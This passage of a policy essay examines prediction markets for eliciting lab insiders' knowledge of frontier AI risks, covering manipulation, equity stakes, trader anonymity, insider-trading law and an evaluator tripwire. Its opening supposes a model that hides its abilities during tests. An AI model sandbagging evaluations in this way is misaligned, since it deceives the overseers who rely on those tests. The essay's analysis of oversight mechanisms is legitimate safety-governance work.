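Some insiders would still lack a good way to trade on what they know. A researcher who suspects that M hides its abilities during tests would expect to profit by betting against the capability contract, but that bet would make M look safer. The researcher could also buy the incident contract, but colleagues might think the combination of a low capability price and a high incident price was a mistake. Another contract could pay if a later, more thorough test finds abilities that the first test missed, but the organiser would have to anticipate that possibility.

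The incident contract is the hardest to settle, because attackers who use resellers or several models may leave no record of which model helped them. The release contract is the easiest, but the lab's managers can choose its outcome, so they should not trade it. The organiser can run all six contracts as one combinatorial market with the logarithmic rule, which gives insiders less reason to hold back complementary facts. The contracts depend on five yes-or-no facts. If these are independent at the start, with the incident at 2 per cent and the other four at even odds, the organiser can lose at most about $67,000 at $10,000 per unit of score.

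### When a price changes the risk

Warnings about dangerous capabilities prompt precautions. NCSC responded to AISI's results in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), and OpenAI delayed public access to GPT-6 Astra after rating it "Critical", according to Mathrubhumi. OpenAI also trained the model to refuse a wider range of requests from users the company flags as potentially high-risk. These precautions are welcome, but they make the price of an incident contract hard to interpret, because a low price may mean either that there is little danger or that traders expect somebody to prevent an incident.

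The problem is worse when the price itself triggers the precautions, because there can then be no correct price once traders take the regulator's reaction into account. Suppose an incident has a 20 per cent chance if nobody intervenes and a 2 per cent chance if the regulator does, and the regulator has promised to intervene whenever the contract trades above 10 cents. At any price above 10 cents, the regulator would intervene and the contract would be worth only 2 cents, while at any lower price it would not intervene and the contract would be worth 20 cents.

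A gradual response solves this problem but narrows the range of prices. Suppose the chance of intervention rises in proportion to the price, reaching 100 per cent at 20 cents, and intervention removes nine-tenths of the risk. A risk of 20 per cent without intervention then produces a price of 10.5 cents, and a risk of 50 per cent produces a price of 15.4 cents. The organiser can calculate the original risk from the price, but only if the traders and the organiser agree on how much intervention reduces it.

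Conditional contracts avoid the circularity. One contract pays if an incident follows a release without extra precautions, and another pays if an incident follows a release with them. The organiser refunds all trades in the contract for the option that the regulator rejects. The first contract can stay at 20 cents and the second at 2 cents, whatever the regulator does. Economists call markets that guide a choice this way decision markets.

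Refunds bring back the problem from the solar and wind example, though. If the regulator always imposes precautions when the first contract trades above 10 cents, nobody can profit from pushing it above that price. As Srinivasan and colleagues also note, every option must have some chance of being chosen. If the regulator waived precautions at random in 5 per cent of cases, the organiser would have to multiply the stakes by twenty in those cases to keep the traders' incentives the same. A regulator that refused to waive precautions at random for a dangerous model might still randomise smaller decisions, such as whether a model gets an extra month of outside testing.

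Even accurate conditional prices may not show what a decision would cause. Srinivasan and colleagues describe a health measure that works but that governments adopt only when mortality is high. The market then correctly predicts more deaths with the measure than without it. The same could happen with AI. Suppose half of models are dangerous and have a 40 per cent chance of causing an incident, while the rest have a 2 per cent chance. Precautions halve either risk, and the regulator imposes them on 90 per cent of the dangerous models and 10 per cent of the others. If traders cannot tell which kind a new model is, the correct price is about 18 cents with precautions and 6 cents without.

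An organiser who took these prices at face value would conclude that precautions triple the risk. If the regulator chose at random, the prices would be 10.5 cents with precautions and 21 without, correctly showing that precautions halve the risk. The distortion also disappears if the regulator acts only on information that the traders have when they set the price. This is hard to arrange when the regulator has confidential evidence.

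### Reading prices that already exist

An organiser could also look at company share prices instead of writing contracts. Shares trade every day, many people follow them, and nobody has to list in advance the events that matter. Two historical cases give some idea of what share prices can reveal.

The space shuttle Challenger exploded on the morning of 28 January 1986. *The complexity of price discovery in an efficient market* (Maloney and Mulherin, 2003) studied the shares of the shuttle's four main contractors. Morton Thiokol, which made the booster rockets, fell 11.86 per cent that day, while Lockheed, Martin Marietta and Rockwell fell only 2 to 3 per cent. Sell orders halted trading in Thiokol on the New York Stock Exchange within 13 minutes of the explosion. A presidential commission took more than four months to conclude that the seals on Thiokol's boosters had failed in the cold.

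Thiokol did depend more on NASA, which accounted for 18 per cent of its sales and 9 to 12 per cent of the other companies'. Maloney and Mulherin calculate that this would explain a fall of only about 4.5 per cent. Thiokol's market value also fell by $200 million, which was close to their estimate of what the disaster eventually cost the company.

But Thiokol's share price did not move before the launch, even though its engineers had recommended a postponement that morning because of the cold, and the company and NASA had known about the seals for at least a year. Maloney and Mulherin found no recorded insider sales on the day of the disaster, although the law did not require engineers and junior managers to report their trades.

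A rough calculation suggests that Thiokol's shares were the wrong security for revealing its engineers' concerns about the launch. If those concerns justified raising the chance of disaster by ten percentage points, the shares should have fallen by about 1.2 per cent, less than their typical daily variation of 1.9 per cent. A contract that paid $1 if the launch failed should have risen by 10 cents.

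In the second case, a secret affected a share price before it became public. In the 1950s Armen Alchian, an economist at the research organisation RAND, wanted to know what fuel the new hydrogen bomb used. He listed the likely metals, found out which companies produced them, and compared their share prices. Lithium Corporation of America stood out. He correctly concluded that the fuel was lithium, and RAND suppressed his paper.

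In *The stock market speaks*, Newhard (2014) reconstructed the study from old newspaper prices. The company's shares rose 73 per cent in two months, from $5.125 at the end of 1953 to $8.875 on the last trading day before the test of 1 March 1954. Over all of 1954 they gained 461 per cent, compared with 61 to 64 per cent for the three other metal producers in the study. Newhard found no sudden commercial news about lithium that could explain so large a rise.

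The records do not match Alchian's account, though. The shares ended 1953 slightly below where they had started the year and reached $13 only three weeks after the test, whereas he remembered them climbing from $2 or $3 in August to about $13 in December, before the test. The price did rise before the test, but less and later than he recalled, so he would have had less evidence.

This method needs a company whose profits depend heavily on the secret. Newhard left out Westinghouse, Monsanto and DuPont because they were too large and diversified for one metal to matter much. It also helps if the secret can move the share price in only one direction. Demand for lithium was good for a lithium producer, and a faulty booster was bad for the company that made it. But a model that can find unknown flaws in software is both more dangerous and more valuable to customers, so an AI company's shares might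 rise on a discovery that should alarm a regulator.

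## Equity, manipulation and anonymity

Most of the guarantees so far assume that traders care only about their winnings. But employees of an AI company may own its shares, which can be worth far more than anything they could win in a prediction market.

Suppose an insider holds $2 million of company equity and has evidence that the chance of an incident is 60 per cent, while a public market prices it at 10 per cent. In a Brier market scaled to $10,000, moving the price from 0.1 to 0.6 earns the insider an average of (0.5)² × $10,000, or $2,500. If the new price alarms investors and the company loses 1 per cent of its value, the insider's equity falls by $20,000.

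The insider would make more money by trading in the wrong direction. If each one-cent rise in the security's price takes $400 off the value of the insider's equity, pushing the price from 10 cents to zero loses an average of $1,100 in the market but adds $4,000 to the equity.

This problem arises only if the contract's price itself affects the value of the shares. *Market Manipulation with Outside Incentives* (Chen, Gao and colleagues) distinguishes a stake in the price from a stake in the event. An incident would hurt the shares whether or not the insider had bet on it, so a risk-neutral insider would ignore that loss when trading. A risk-averse one might buy the incident contract as insurance and push its price too high, but probably not by much. Suppose an insider has logarithmic utility (a standard model of risk aversion), has no wealth except the $2 million in shares, and would lose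 a fifth of it in an incident. This insider would push a correct price of 10 cents up to about 12.

### When colleagues know about the stake

Colleagues who know that a trader has a stake in the price can allow for it. Chen, Gao and colleagues modelled this with two traders, Alice and Bob, who each trade once under the logarithmic rule. Alice trades first and also receives an outside payment that rises with the final market price. Their example is a vaccine maker trading in a flu market whose price the government will use to decide how much vaccine to buy.

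In one numerical example, Alice's evidence puts the chance of widespread flu at either 64 per cent (strong evidence) or 54 per cent (weak evidence). The stakes are $10,000 per unit of score, and an outside party pays Alice $100 for each cent on the final price. If Alice has weak evidence but trades as if it were strong, she loses about $210 in the market and gains $1,000 outside it, provided Bob believes her. Bob therefore has no reason to trust that her trades reflect her evidence.

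When Alice's evidence is strong, she can still convince Bob by exaggerating it. She raises the price to about 75 cents instead of 64, which costs her about $280. If her evidence were weak, copying that trade would cost her as much as she could gain from it, so Bob can infer that the evidence is strong and set the correct final price. When her evidence is weak she cannot fool Bob, so she may as well trade honestly. Chen, Gao and colleagues compare this to Spence's model of the job market, in which productive workers get an education to distinguish themselves from less productive ones, who would find it harder.

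In a lab, the exaggeration would go the other way. An engineer who owned shares in the lab and had reassuring evidence would bet very heavily against an incident, so colleagues would take a smaller bet as bad news.

This works only if Alice is willing to exaggerate at least as far with strong evidence as with weak. Under the logarithmic rule, this condition always holds if her signal and Bob's are independent. Even then, other equilibria may exist in which she sometimes or always makes the same trade whatever she knows. Chen, Gao and colleagues give reasons to expect the informative equilibrium, such as that Alice profits more from it in many cases, but they say it is hard to predict which equilibrium real traders would reach.

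The logarithmic rule also lets Alice convince Bob at stakes where the Brier rule would not. If the outside payment were $400 for each cent added to the price, as in the equity example, she would have to raise the price to 89 cents and lose about $2,240 to be believed. Under the Brier rule, no trade would convince him, because she could profit from fooling him. With weak evidence, even the most extreme trade would cost her only $2,916, less than the $4,000 she would gain.

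Bob must also know that Alice has a stake. If he knows only that she might have one, he can't tell whether she moved the price to 64 cents because she has strong evidence and no stake, or weak evidence and a large stake. Chen, Gao and colleagues prove that if the possible stake is large enough, some information is then always lost, however unlikely the stake is. The loss could be slight if few traders have a stake. But lab staff may not know how many shares their colleagues own, or who has already sold.

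### Offsetting equity

The organiser could try to outweigh equity by raising the stakes. *Strategy-Proof Incentives for Predictions* notes that multiplying a scoring rule by a constant doesn't change what it motivates, but this holds only for traders with nothing else to gain or lose. Let *S* be the stakes per unit of Brier score, and let *K* be the equity an insider would lose if the price rose from zero to $1. An insider who believes the probability is *p* does best by moving the price to

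*p* − *K* / (2*S*),

or to zero if this is negative. In the example, *K* is $40,000 and *p* is 0.6.

| Stakes per unit of score | Insider's best price | Organiser's maximum loss, opening at 10 cents |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 0 cents | $8,100 |
| $80,000 | 35 cents | $64,800 |
| $400,000 | 55 cents | $324,000 |
| $2 million | 59 cents | $1.62 million |

At $80,000, the trading profit from an honest forecast exactly covers the $20,000 loss on the shares, but the insider still does better by stopping halfway. These amounts are for one contract, and an insider with ten times as much equity would need stakes ten times as high.

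A cheaper option is to refund what an honest trade costs the insider. Chen, Gao and colleagues cite Boutilier's work on payments that restore an expert's incentive to be honest by offsetting their own interest in a decision. Here, the organiser would pay the insider $400 for each cent they add to the price and charge $400 for each cent they take off, so the refund for moving the price from 10 to 60 cents would be $20,000.

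To set the refund, the organiser would have to know how many shares each trader owns and how strongly the value of those shares responds to the prediction-market price. At stakes of $10,000, a 25% error in the refund would shift the insider's best price by 50 cents. At $400,000, the same error would shift it by just over a cent, so refunds may work best alongside higher stakes. An insider who had secretly sold their shares would also profit from pushing the price too high.

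It may be easier to recruit traders who own no shares, such as outside testers or the AI evaluators that Abaluck proposes. Refunds also don't help an employee who expects to miss a promotion because of a bad forecast.

### Deliberate manipulation

Some traders may enter the market mainly to move its price. A lab might want a low incident price so that it can release a model, while a rival might want a high one. The usual reply is that other traders will profit by correcting the price. Hanson and Oprea (2009), in *A manipulator can aid prediction market accuracy*, present a model in which a manipulator can even make prices more accurate on average, because manipulation increases the reward for informed trading and so gives people more reason to become informed.

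An experiment by Hanson, Oprea and Porter in 2006 supports the usual reply to concerns about manipulation, that other traders will offset it. They gave some traders a bonus that rose with the median price. The other traders knew about the bonuses and accepted lower prices, so the market stayed as accurate as it was without manipulators.

Deck, Lin and Porter (2013), in *Affecting policy by manipulating prediction markets*, tested a much more determined attack. Eight traders received clues, each right two-thirds of the time, about whether an asset was worth 0 or 100. Forecasters watched the market and invested according to what they thought the asset was worth. In 16 of the 20 periods, the market also contained a manipulator who knew the true value, had plenty of cash and earned money only from the forecasters' mistakes. These manipulators made prices uninformative and misled the forecasters.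 They mainly affected completed trades. Outstanding offers to buy and sell remained informative, but a market that trades only through an automated market maker has no such offers.

A company trying to hide a danger would resemble Deck and colleagues' manipulators more than Hanson's. If the true chance of an incident is 60 per cent, pushing the price from 60 cents down to 10 costs the company an expected $2,500 at $10,000 stakes. An insider who pushes the price back to 60 cents expects to gain $2,500 but risks losing $3,500. After a hundred rounds, the company's expected loss is $250,000, which a large AI company could easily afford, while the insider has $350,000 at risk.

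The effects of manipulation can also last on real platforms. Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, randomly divided 817 Manifold markets, many of them about AI, into three groups. They raised the price by five percentage points in one group, lowered it by five in another and left the third alone. The price gap between the first two groups began at about 10 points and was still 7.5 after a week, 6.9 after 30 days and 5.6 after 60 days.

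Markets with more traders corrected faster. Within a week, those with at least the median number of traders had undone 33 per cent of the change, compared with 17 per cent for those with fewer. Markets on questions that also appeared on Metaculus, another forecasting site, had undone 47 per cent, compared with 23 per cent for the rest, although this difference was only weakly significant. A market on a lab's secrets would have few traders and no outside forecast for them to check against. A smaller follow-up, in markets where traders could exchange the currency for dollars, gave broadly similar results at an average cost of $15.72 per trade.

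Rasooly and Rozzi's shocks were small enough to look plausible, and larger ones might have attracted more opposition. Their model suggests a more basic reason the effects lasted, which is that traders who learn from the price partly adopt the manipulator's false estimate. If they always accept the market's estimate, nobody corrects it. The earlier theorems rely on the same kind of learning to combine insiders' evidence, so a market that effectively spreads one employee's private knowledge may also spread a manipulator's false estimate.

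Past attempts to manipulate prediction markets have had mixed results. Before Berlin's 1999 state elections, a party emailed its members urging them to buy its contracts, but the effect on the price was temporary. Rothschild and Sethi (2015) examined two years of trades on the 2012 American presidential election and found evidence of a sustained and modestly successful attempt at manipulation by a well-funded trader.

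Manipulating a conditional market can be free because, as *Manipulation in Conditional Decision Markets* points out, a trade has no financial effect if the organiser later voids the market. In the earlier example, a regulator imposes precautions whenever the contract on a release without them trades above 10 cents. A rival can push the price to 15 cents, trigger the precautions and get its money back when the market is voided. If a lab pushes the price below 10 cents, its bets stand and it can lose money on them, so creating a false alarm is cheaper than creating false reassurance.

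Suspicion of manipulation can do damage even when it is unfounded. *Manipulation and (mis)trust in prediction markets*, by Choo, Kaplan and Zultan, reports experiments in which managers made too little use of the information in prices when manipulators were present, and chose worse policies when they merely suspected manipulation. Critics of the Policy Analysis Market, a planned American market on geopolitical events, worried that terrorists would trade to distract attention from their real targets, and the government cancelled the project in 2003. Rasooly and Rozzi note that the market would not have allowed bets on where or when attacks would happen.

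### Causing or hiding the event

A market that pays people for predicting an unlikely event also pays them for causing it. If an incident contract trades at 2 cents, someone able to guarantee an incident can earn $9,604 under the Brier rule at $10,000 stakes. The logarithmic rule, which better rewards warnings about rare dangers, would pay $39,120.

Chen, Gao and colleagues report that Shi, Conitzer and Guo worked out in 2009 which scoring rules reward honest forecasts without encouraging harmful actions. The organiser of the Brier market could achieve this by promising each trader a separate $20,000 bonus if no incident happens. The bonus doesn't depend on the forecast, so it gives a risk-neutral trader no reason to lie, but a trader who caused an incident would lose more than they could win. With 40 traders, the organiser would have to pay $800,000 in every year without an incident.

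Company shares also deter sabotage, at no cost to the organiser. If an incident cuts the company's value by 1 per cent, an insider with $2 million of equity loses $20,000. Recruiting traders who own no shares therefore makes forecasts more honest but removes this deterrent.

Few employees would cause a disaster for a few thousand dollars, but smaller abuses are easier to imagine. A safeguards engineer who knows of a flaw could bet that outside testers will break the safeguards, then delay fixing it until they do. Someone who has bet that there will be no containment failure could leave a failure out of the records the auditor will use.

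The organiser could bar people from trading on outcomes they control, but those people often know the most. A ban also fails if a friend trades for them. *On Manipulation in Prediction Markets When Participants Influence Outcomes Directly* (Chakraborty and Das, 2014) models a related problem in which traders do not know whether everyone who can affect the outcome is in the market.

### Anonymity in a small market

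If only three people know that a test went badly and the price jumps from 10 to 60 cents, a manager has three suspects, even if the platform hides every trader's name. Employees may expect dismissal or prosecution if the manager identifies them. *The Possibilities and Limitations of Private Prediction Markets* (Cummings, Pennock and Wortman Vaughan, 2016) suggests that employees may also hesitate to bet against their own team for fear of insulting colleagues or angering management.

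Anonymity conflicts with the remedy for outside stakes, which is to disclose them. Bob can interpret Alice's trade correctly only if he knows that she made it and what she stands to gain. Publishing each trader's shareholding would help colleagues interpret the price, but it would also help a manager work out who was trading.

Cummings and colleagues use differential privacy, a standard that limits how much changing one person's input can change the probability of anything an observer might see. A number called ε (epsilon) sets the limit. When ε is 1, the probability can change by a factor of at most about 2.7. A manager who thought there was a one-in-three chance that a particular engineer had given a warning could become at most 58 per cent sure of it.

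The same limit applies to what an observer can learn about the danger. If one insider holds all the evidence and the published price meets this standard, an observer who starts with a 10 per cent estimate of the danger cannot justify raising it above 23 per cent after seeing the price. If three insiders independently report the same evidence, the limit rises to 69 per cent. A public price can therefore be both strongly private and informative only when several people know the fact.

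### A private market with one round

The organiser can avoid this limit by receiving the forecasts directly and keeping them secret. Cummings and colleagues designed a private version of a one-round betting scheme in which each person submits a probability and a wager. In the ordinary version, a person's profit is

wager × (own score − average score),

where larger wagers count for more in the average. All the profits add up to zero, so if everyone except one person compares results, they can work out what that person won and perhaps what they forecast.

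The private version scales down all the scores, then replaces each one in the average with a random number whose mean is the scaled score. Honest forecasting remains the best strategy and nobody can lose more than their wager, but the organiser breaks even only on average. With ε at 1, expected profits fall to about 63 per cent of their usual size.

The scheme keeps forecasts private but not wagers, so a large wager might reveal that someone knows something. Giving everyone the same compulsory stake would prevent this. The organiser must still avoid publishing a summary that exposes an individual's forecast.

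A regulator willing to lose money can more simply pay each person separately by a scoring rule. Cummings and colleagues note that this easily achieves privacy, but payouts no longer match the money taken in, and people can profit from fake accounts. Neither seems a serious problem for a regulator with a budget and a list of verified staff. In the earlier example, though, the regulator would pay three people for the same fact, for a total of $7,500 compared with $2,500 in a market.

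The larger drawback of a single round is that participants don't learn from each other, so the organiser would have to ask the deployment and safeguards insiders about the different facts they know, then combine the answers.

### Why continuous trading is harder to hide

In an ordinary market with an automated market maker, anyone who watches the prices can reconstruct every trade. The market maker could hide trades by adding random noise to its prices, but traders can exploit the noise. Suppose a trader believes the correct price is 60 cents. The trader buys whenever noise moves the price below 60 and sells whenever noise moves it above 60. Each trade has a positive expected profit, which the organiser must pay.

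Cummings and colleagues proved that a market of this kind cannot combine bounded loss with lasting privacy. The organiser's losses have no limit unless the noise added to prices fades, and once it fades, later trades become visible. If losses are bounded, the factor by which one trade can change the probability of what observers see (e^ε, or about 2.7 when ε is 1) has to grow faster than in proportion to the number of trades, so the privacy guarantee soon becomes almost worthless.

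The result applies to markets with no fixed limit on the number of trades, and Cummings and colleagues suggest some ways round it. A fee on every trade could stop people from profiting from the noise, but a high fee would also discourage informed trades. A minimum trade size might help, although a trader could still cause unlimited losses in preliminary simulations with standard kinds of noise. An earlier design avoids the problem by fixing the number of trades in advance, which an organiser could do with a known group of staff.

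Batch trading would make anonymity easier to protect. If the organiser collected sealed orders all week and published one price on Friday, nobody could match a trade to the minute when an engineer left a meeting. There would also be only 52 prices a year to protect. But if only three people knew a test result, a jump from 10 to 60 cents would still point to them. Colleagues would also pool evidence more slowly, because they would have to wait a week to respond to each other's trades.

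Abaluck proposes giving staff seed money and requiring them to trade, which would make taking part unremarkable. But a nervous employee could comply with a trade that barely moves the price, and an informative trade would still stand out. Compulsory trading therefore protects people best when the organiser also keeps individual trades secret.

Hiding prices from everyone except the organiser offers stronger protection. Investors could no longer react directly to the price, and managers would have less evidence for tracing a warning to its source. Managers might still guess the source if the regulator suddenly demanded a test that only three people had reason to request. Hidden prices also stop traders from learning from one another, so they suit a regulator that already knows which separate facts to ask about, but are little help in finding a danger that employees could discover only by reacting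 to each other's trades.

### Prices that reveal too much

A price can also inform people who would misuse it. Suppose a model's safeguards have exactly one serious weakness, which could be in any of five places. An attacker with time to investigate only one has a 20 per cent chance of choosing correctly. If the organiser runs a public contract on each place and one trades at 80 cents, the attacker's chance rises to 80 per cent. Even without any trades, the attacker can learn where to look from the wording of the contracts.

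One public contract on whether any serious weakness exists would reveal less than separate contracts on single facts. But insiders often need the separate contracts to trade, and those are the most dangerous to publish. An organiser could use sealed forecasts for the detailed questions and keep a public market for the broad one, although attackers would still learn from a sudden rise in the public price that a search was worthwhile.

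Contract prices could also reveal commercial secrets. Rivals could infer from a high price on a capability contract that a difficult research method had worked, and a release contract could reveal a launch date. Labs would have good reason to resist such contracts even if they had no dangerous capabilities to hide. Rivals might also respond to a high price on a capability contract by speeding up their own work, which could increase the risk the organiser is trying to measure.

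Publishing prices only after the lab has repaired a weakness or released the model would reduce these harms. But the public could not check in time whether the regulator had ignored a warning, and a lab that wanted to keep its prices secret could delay the repair.

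## Who may trade on inside knowledge

Even a market with secret prices needs people who are free to trade in it. AI company employees who bet on confidential information currently risk losing their jobs and perhaps being prosecuted.

Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI* relays a February 2026 Wired report that OpenAI had dismissed an employee for using confidential company information on outside prediction markets such as Polymarket. OpenAI reminded staff that they may not use such information for personal gain. Unusual Whales, a financial data platform, had separately flagged 77 positions in 60 Polymarket-style accounts as possible insider bets on OpenAI, including bets on the release dates of Sora and GPT-5. Thirteen accounts, all opened within 40 hours of the unveiling of OpenAI's browser, bet a total of $309,486 on the browser's launch date.

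On 27 May 2026 US authorities charged Michele Spagnuolo, a Google software engineer living in Switzerland, over trades in Polymarket contracts on who would top Google's annual Year in Search ranking. According to the law firm Sidley's *Prediction Market “Insider Trading” Revisited*, Spagnuolo allegedly used an internal tool to look up the confidential results at least twice between October and December 2025, and traded soon afterwards. He first bet that Kendrick Lamar would be the most-searched person, then allegedly switched to the singer d4vd when Google's data changed. He allegedly staked about $2.75 million across 25 outcomes and made about $1.2 million in profit, according to another law firm's summary, Debevoise's *DOJ and CFTC Bring First-Ever Prediction Markets Insider Trading Charge* (2026).

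Prosecutors charged him with commodities fraud, wire fraud and money laundering. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American derivatives, filed a civil complaint the same day. His lawyers filed a motion to dismiss on 2 September, the latest step reported. According to Slashdot's *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling* (2026), which quotes Wired, they argue that the contracts were ordinary bets, that American law does not cover a foreigner betting on a foreign platform, and that the information had no commercial value to Google.

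All the bets described in these reports concerned products or search rankings, not evidence of danger. That doesn't show that staff would refuse to trade on safety evidence, because people can bet only on the contracts a platform lists, and a contract on a launch date is much easier to settle than one on a hidden weakness. The nearest case is the Manifold market, where users bet on the publication of a statement about extinction risk.

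### What makes a trade unlawful

American law is more permissive about trading on private information in derivatives markets than in share markets. *Prediction Markets and Market Misconduct* (Levin, Deegan and colleagues, 2026) explains that under the CFTC's Rule 180.1, traders generally need not disclose what they know. A trade is unlawful if the trader deceptively obtained or used confidential information, in breach of a duty to its source. A farmer may therefore trade on what she knows about her own harvest, but an employee who secretly trades on the employer's data commits what lawyers call misappropriation.

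Gannon Van Dyke, an American soldier, is testing a version of the argument that employees may bet on a secret as long as they tell nobody. Prosecutors allege that he helped plan the January 2026 raid that captured Venezuela's president, and that he turned $33,934 into more than $400,000 by betting on it. He has pleaded not guilty. Inquisitr's *Soldier Gannon Van Dyke goes on trial accused of winning $400,000* (2026) reports that jury selection began on 7 December. The judge has ruled that, unless he testifies, his lawyers may not argue that he is innocent because he kept his nondisclosure agreements.

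The jury must also decide whether his contracts were "swaps", a class of derivatives covered by the federal rules. Three of the five charges could depend on the answer. Prosecutors say the contracts qualify because they paid out on events "associated with a potential financial, economic, or commercial consequence", while the defence says they were bets.

The CFTC maintains that it alone has authority over prediction markets, and in October it proposed to write that position into its rules (Law360, *CFTC Proposes Rules To Codify Prediction Market Authority*). Not all courts have accepted this. In November, a federal judge in Manhattan ruled that one platform's sports contracts were not swaps and refused to stop New York from enforcing its gambling laws against the platform (Tupikova, 2026, *Novig Contracts Are Not Swaps, New York Judge Rules*). On 4 December, another federal judge rejected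 the federal government's request to temporarily block Utah from enforcing its gambling law against a prediction market (Raw Story, 2026, *Trump DOJ's 'absurd' gamble to rescue billion-dollar firm craps out*).

For AI contracts, the answer may depend on the event's economic consequences. A cyberattack that costs $100 million plainly has them. A model's success on a test network looks more like Google's search ranking, which Sidley notes seems to matter mainly to Google's own revenue. The removal of Venezuela's president, by contrast, could affect world oil prices.

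An employee would gain little from a ruling that a contract is not a swap. A state might then treat the contract as illegal gambling, and prosecutors could still charge the employee with wire fraud, though they would have to show that the information was the company's property. In July 2025 an appeals court overturned the wire fraud conviction of a former executive at OpenSea, a marketplace for digital collectibles, who had traded on which collections its homepage would feature. The court held that confidential business information counts as property only if it has independent economic value to the business.

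Evidence of a dangerous capability would often pass that test, because it also shows rivals how good the model is. A note that a safeguard is weak is less obviously valuable, although the company might lose customers if it became public. Prosecutors could avoid the question by charging commodities fraud, which does not require the information to be property, but that charge would apply only if the contract is a swap.

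The same risks apply to outsiders who see a company's records. *KPMG Employee Reportedly Faces Charges Over Polymarket Bets on Audit Clients* (Tupikova, September 2026) describes a case involving an employee of an accounting firm. Outside testers and auditors of AI labs should therefore not assume they may trade just because the lab doesn't employ them.

### Which events exchanges may list

The organiser also has to find an exchange that can list the contract. Congress allows the CFTC to block contracts that involve unlawful activity, terrorism, assassination, war or gaming if it finds them contrary to the public interest. According to the law firm Cahill, the agency's 2011 rule banned all five categories without defining them or requiring a finding about the public interest. Nearly every attempt to apply the rule led to a dispute.

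On 4 December 2026 the CFTC approved a replacement rule. EconoTimes' *CFTC Establishes 90-Day Review Process for Certain Event Contracts* (2026) reports that the agency will put contracts in these categories through a 90-day review and can still block them. The rule takes effect 60 days after publication, according to CoinLab's *CFTC finalizes public-interest test for prediction markets* (2026).

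An example from the CFTC's June proposal suggests where the boundary may lie. According to The Block's *CFTC unveils sweeping rule proposal for fast-growing prediction markets*, a contract on whether Islamic State would kill more than ten civilians in an attack in Baghdad involves terrorism, and the CFTC contrasted it with a contract on whether the American airport security agency would improve its screening.

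On that reasoning, a contract on a biological attack would probably need a public-interest review, and so would one on a serious cyberattack, since hacking is a crime. Contracts on a safeguards test or a release date look more like the airport screening example. These are also the contracts insiders can trade on most easily. The organiser might therefore have to keep contracts on the incident itself off a public exchange and estimate its probability from the prices of the other contracts.

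New reporting rules will make public exchanges less attractive to employees who fear being identified. From 29 January 2027, exchanges must collect data on traders' identities (Tupikova, 2026, *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule*). A leading platform also plans to verify some users' employers before they trade in markets with a high risk of insider trading, according to Sidley. These checks could help an organiser confirm that traders work at a lab, but they also create a record that somebody could use to identify a dissenter.

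### Should insiders be allowed to trade?

Robin Hanson argues that insiders should trade because "the purpose of the market is to inform decisions" (quoted in Hong, 2026, *Kalshi cracks down on insider trading*). Polymarket's chief executive, Shayne Coplan, took a similar view in 2025, praising the incentive to "divulge information to the market".

Evidence that informed traders move prices towards the truth supports letting insiders trade, but the value of a more accurate price depends on what the insiders know. Few people benefit from learning about a browser launch 40 hours early. But if a price revealed before a model's release that its safeguards didn't work, the company or a regulator could act on it.

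Employers can reasonably keep some secrets. Prosecutors say that Google's coordinated release of its rankings attracts users and advertisers, and that an early leak would make the release less valuable. An AI lab has stronger reasons to protect research methods and unfixed security flaws. But it may also want to hide a bad test result just to avoid scrutiny, and the public has less reason to respect that wish.

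Trading can also make employers more secretive. Debevoise advises companies to consider whether they sufficiently restrict, log and review access to sensitive data. If a lab responded to insider bets by showing evaluation results to fewer people, fewer staff could notice a problem. For this reason alone, unauthorised trading seems a poor way to learn about dangers at a lab.

Other traders complain instead that they lose money to people who already know the answer. Traders who lost this way supplied part of the estimated $143 million in unusual profits on Polymarket. This complaint mostly disappears if the organiser funds the market maker, because the organiser has chosen to pay for the information. It applies fully to an open platform where the public bets against lab staff.

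Suspicion of cheating also threatens the platforms. Kalshi opened more than 200 investigations in 2025 and exceeded that total in the first quarter of 2026, according to ABC News' *'Survival is at stake'* (2026). After bettors predicted the winner of the television contest *Survivor* very accurately, its host accused prediction markets of "incentivizing people to lie, cheat and steal". Public support for an AI safety market would be hard to keep if its best-known traders were employees who had secretly profited from a danger they could have reported.

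The Policy Analysis Market shows that public objections can end a project before anyone learns whether it works. DARPA, the American military's research agency, funded the market to forecast political and military developments in the Middle East, and Hanson helped design it. Illustrations on its website mentioned the possible assassination of Yasser Arafat, and in July 2003 Senators Ron Wyden and Byron Dorgan denounced the project as government-sponsored betting on terrorism. The Pentagon cancelled the project the next day.

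A regulator that paid AI staff to bet on mass deaths would invite the same attack the senators made on a government-run market. The public may have become more tolerant now that people bet openly on wars and military raids, but private companies run those markets. The regulator could probably defend payments for accurate forecasts of safety tests more easily, even if the mathematics were identical.

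### What an authorised market would need

In an authorised market, staff would need permission to use what they know. Misappropriation depends on deceiving the source of the information, so written consent from the lab should remove the main basis for a charge. The consent would have to name the contracts staff may trade and the kinds of information they may use. It could not cover secrets that belong to somebody else, such as a customer's data or a government's unpublished test results.

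A lab that can withdraw its consent can close the market as soon as the price becomes embarrassing, so it would have to consent for a fixed period, perhaps as a condition of a regulator's approval. If labs refused, only a statute could authorise the trading. The statute would have to protect traders from both dismissal and prosecution, and specify how state gambling laws apply. A market in which staff could stake only the organiser's money might be easier to reconcile with those laws, since staff could not lose their savings.

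Some people would be unsuitable traders even with consent. Levin and colleagues distinguish the risk that people trade on confidential information from the risk that they influence the event they are betting on. An authorised market would be meant to encourage trading on confidential information, but it would still have to prevent traders from influencing the event. A release manager who must stay out of the contract on a model's release could still trade the contract on its safeguards test. The organiser would also want to know which traders own company shares.

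Paying for the market seems to be a smaller problem than keeping it independent. The six cyberattack contracts described earlier had a maximum subsidy of about $67,000, which any large lab or regulator could afford. But if a lab funded the market, its staff might doubt that their trades would stay secret, and its managers could end the market by cutting the budget. A public agency or a charity would be more independent, although an agency would face the objections raised in 2003.

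Finally, someone has to read the prices and have the power to respond. Google's internal markets attracted thousands of people, but staff saw little sign that executives paid attention. Whoever monitors a safety market should have the power to demand records and question staff, and a deadline for responding to large price changes. A sealed log of prices and responses would let a later inquiry find out whether that person had ignored a warning.

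### Abaluck's tripwire

Abaluck assigns most of these roles to a government agency or its contractor, which would run AI evaluators inside every frontier lab. Each evaluator would independently forecast specified dangers over periods of one to twelve months, assuming the lab continued its current or planned work. A high enough probability would trigger regulation, most naturally a pause in frontier development, followed by an audit by people. Work could resume once the forecast risk of resuming had fallen for a fixed period.

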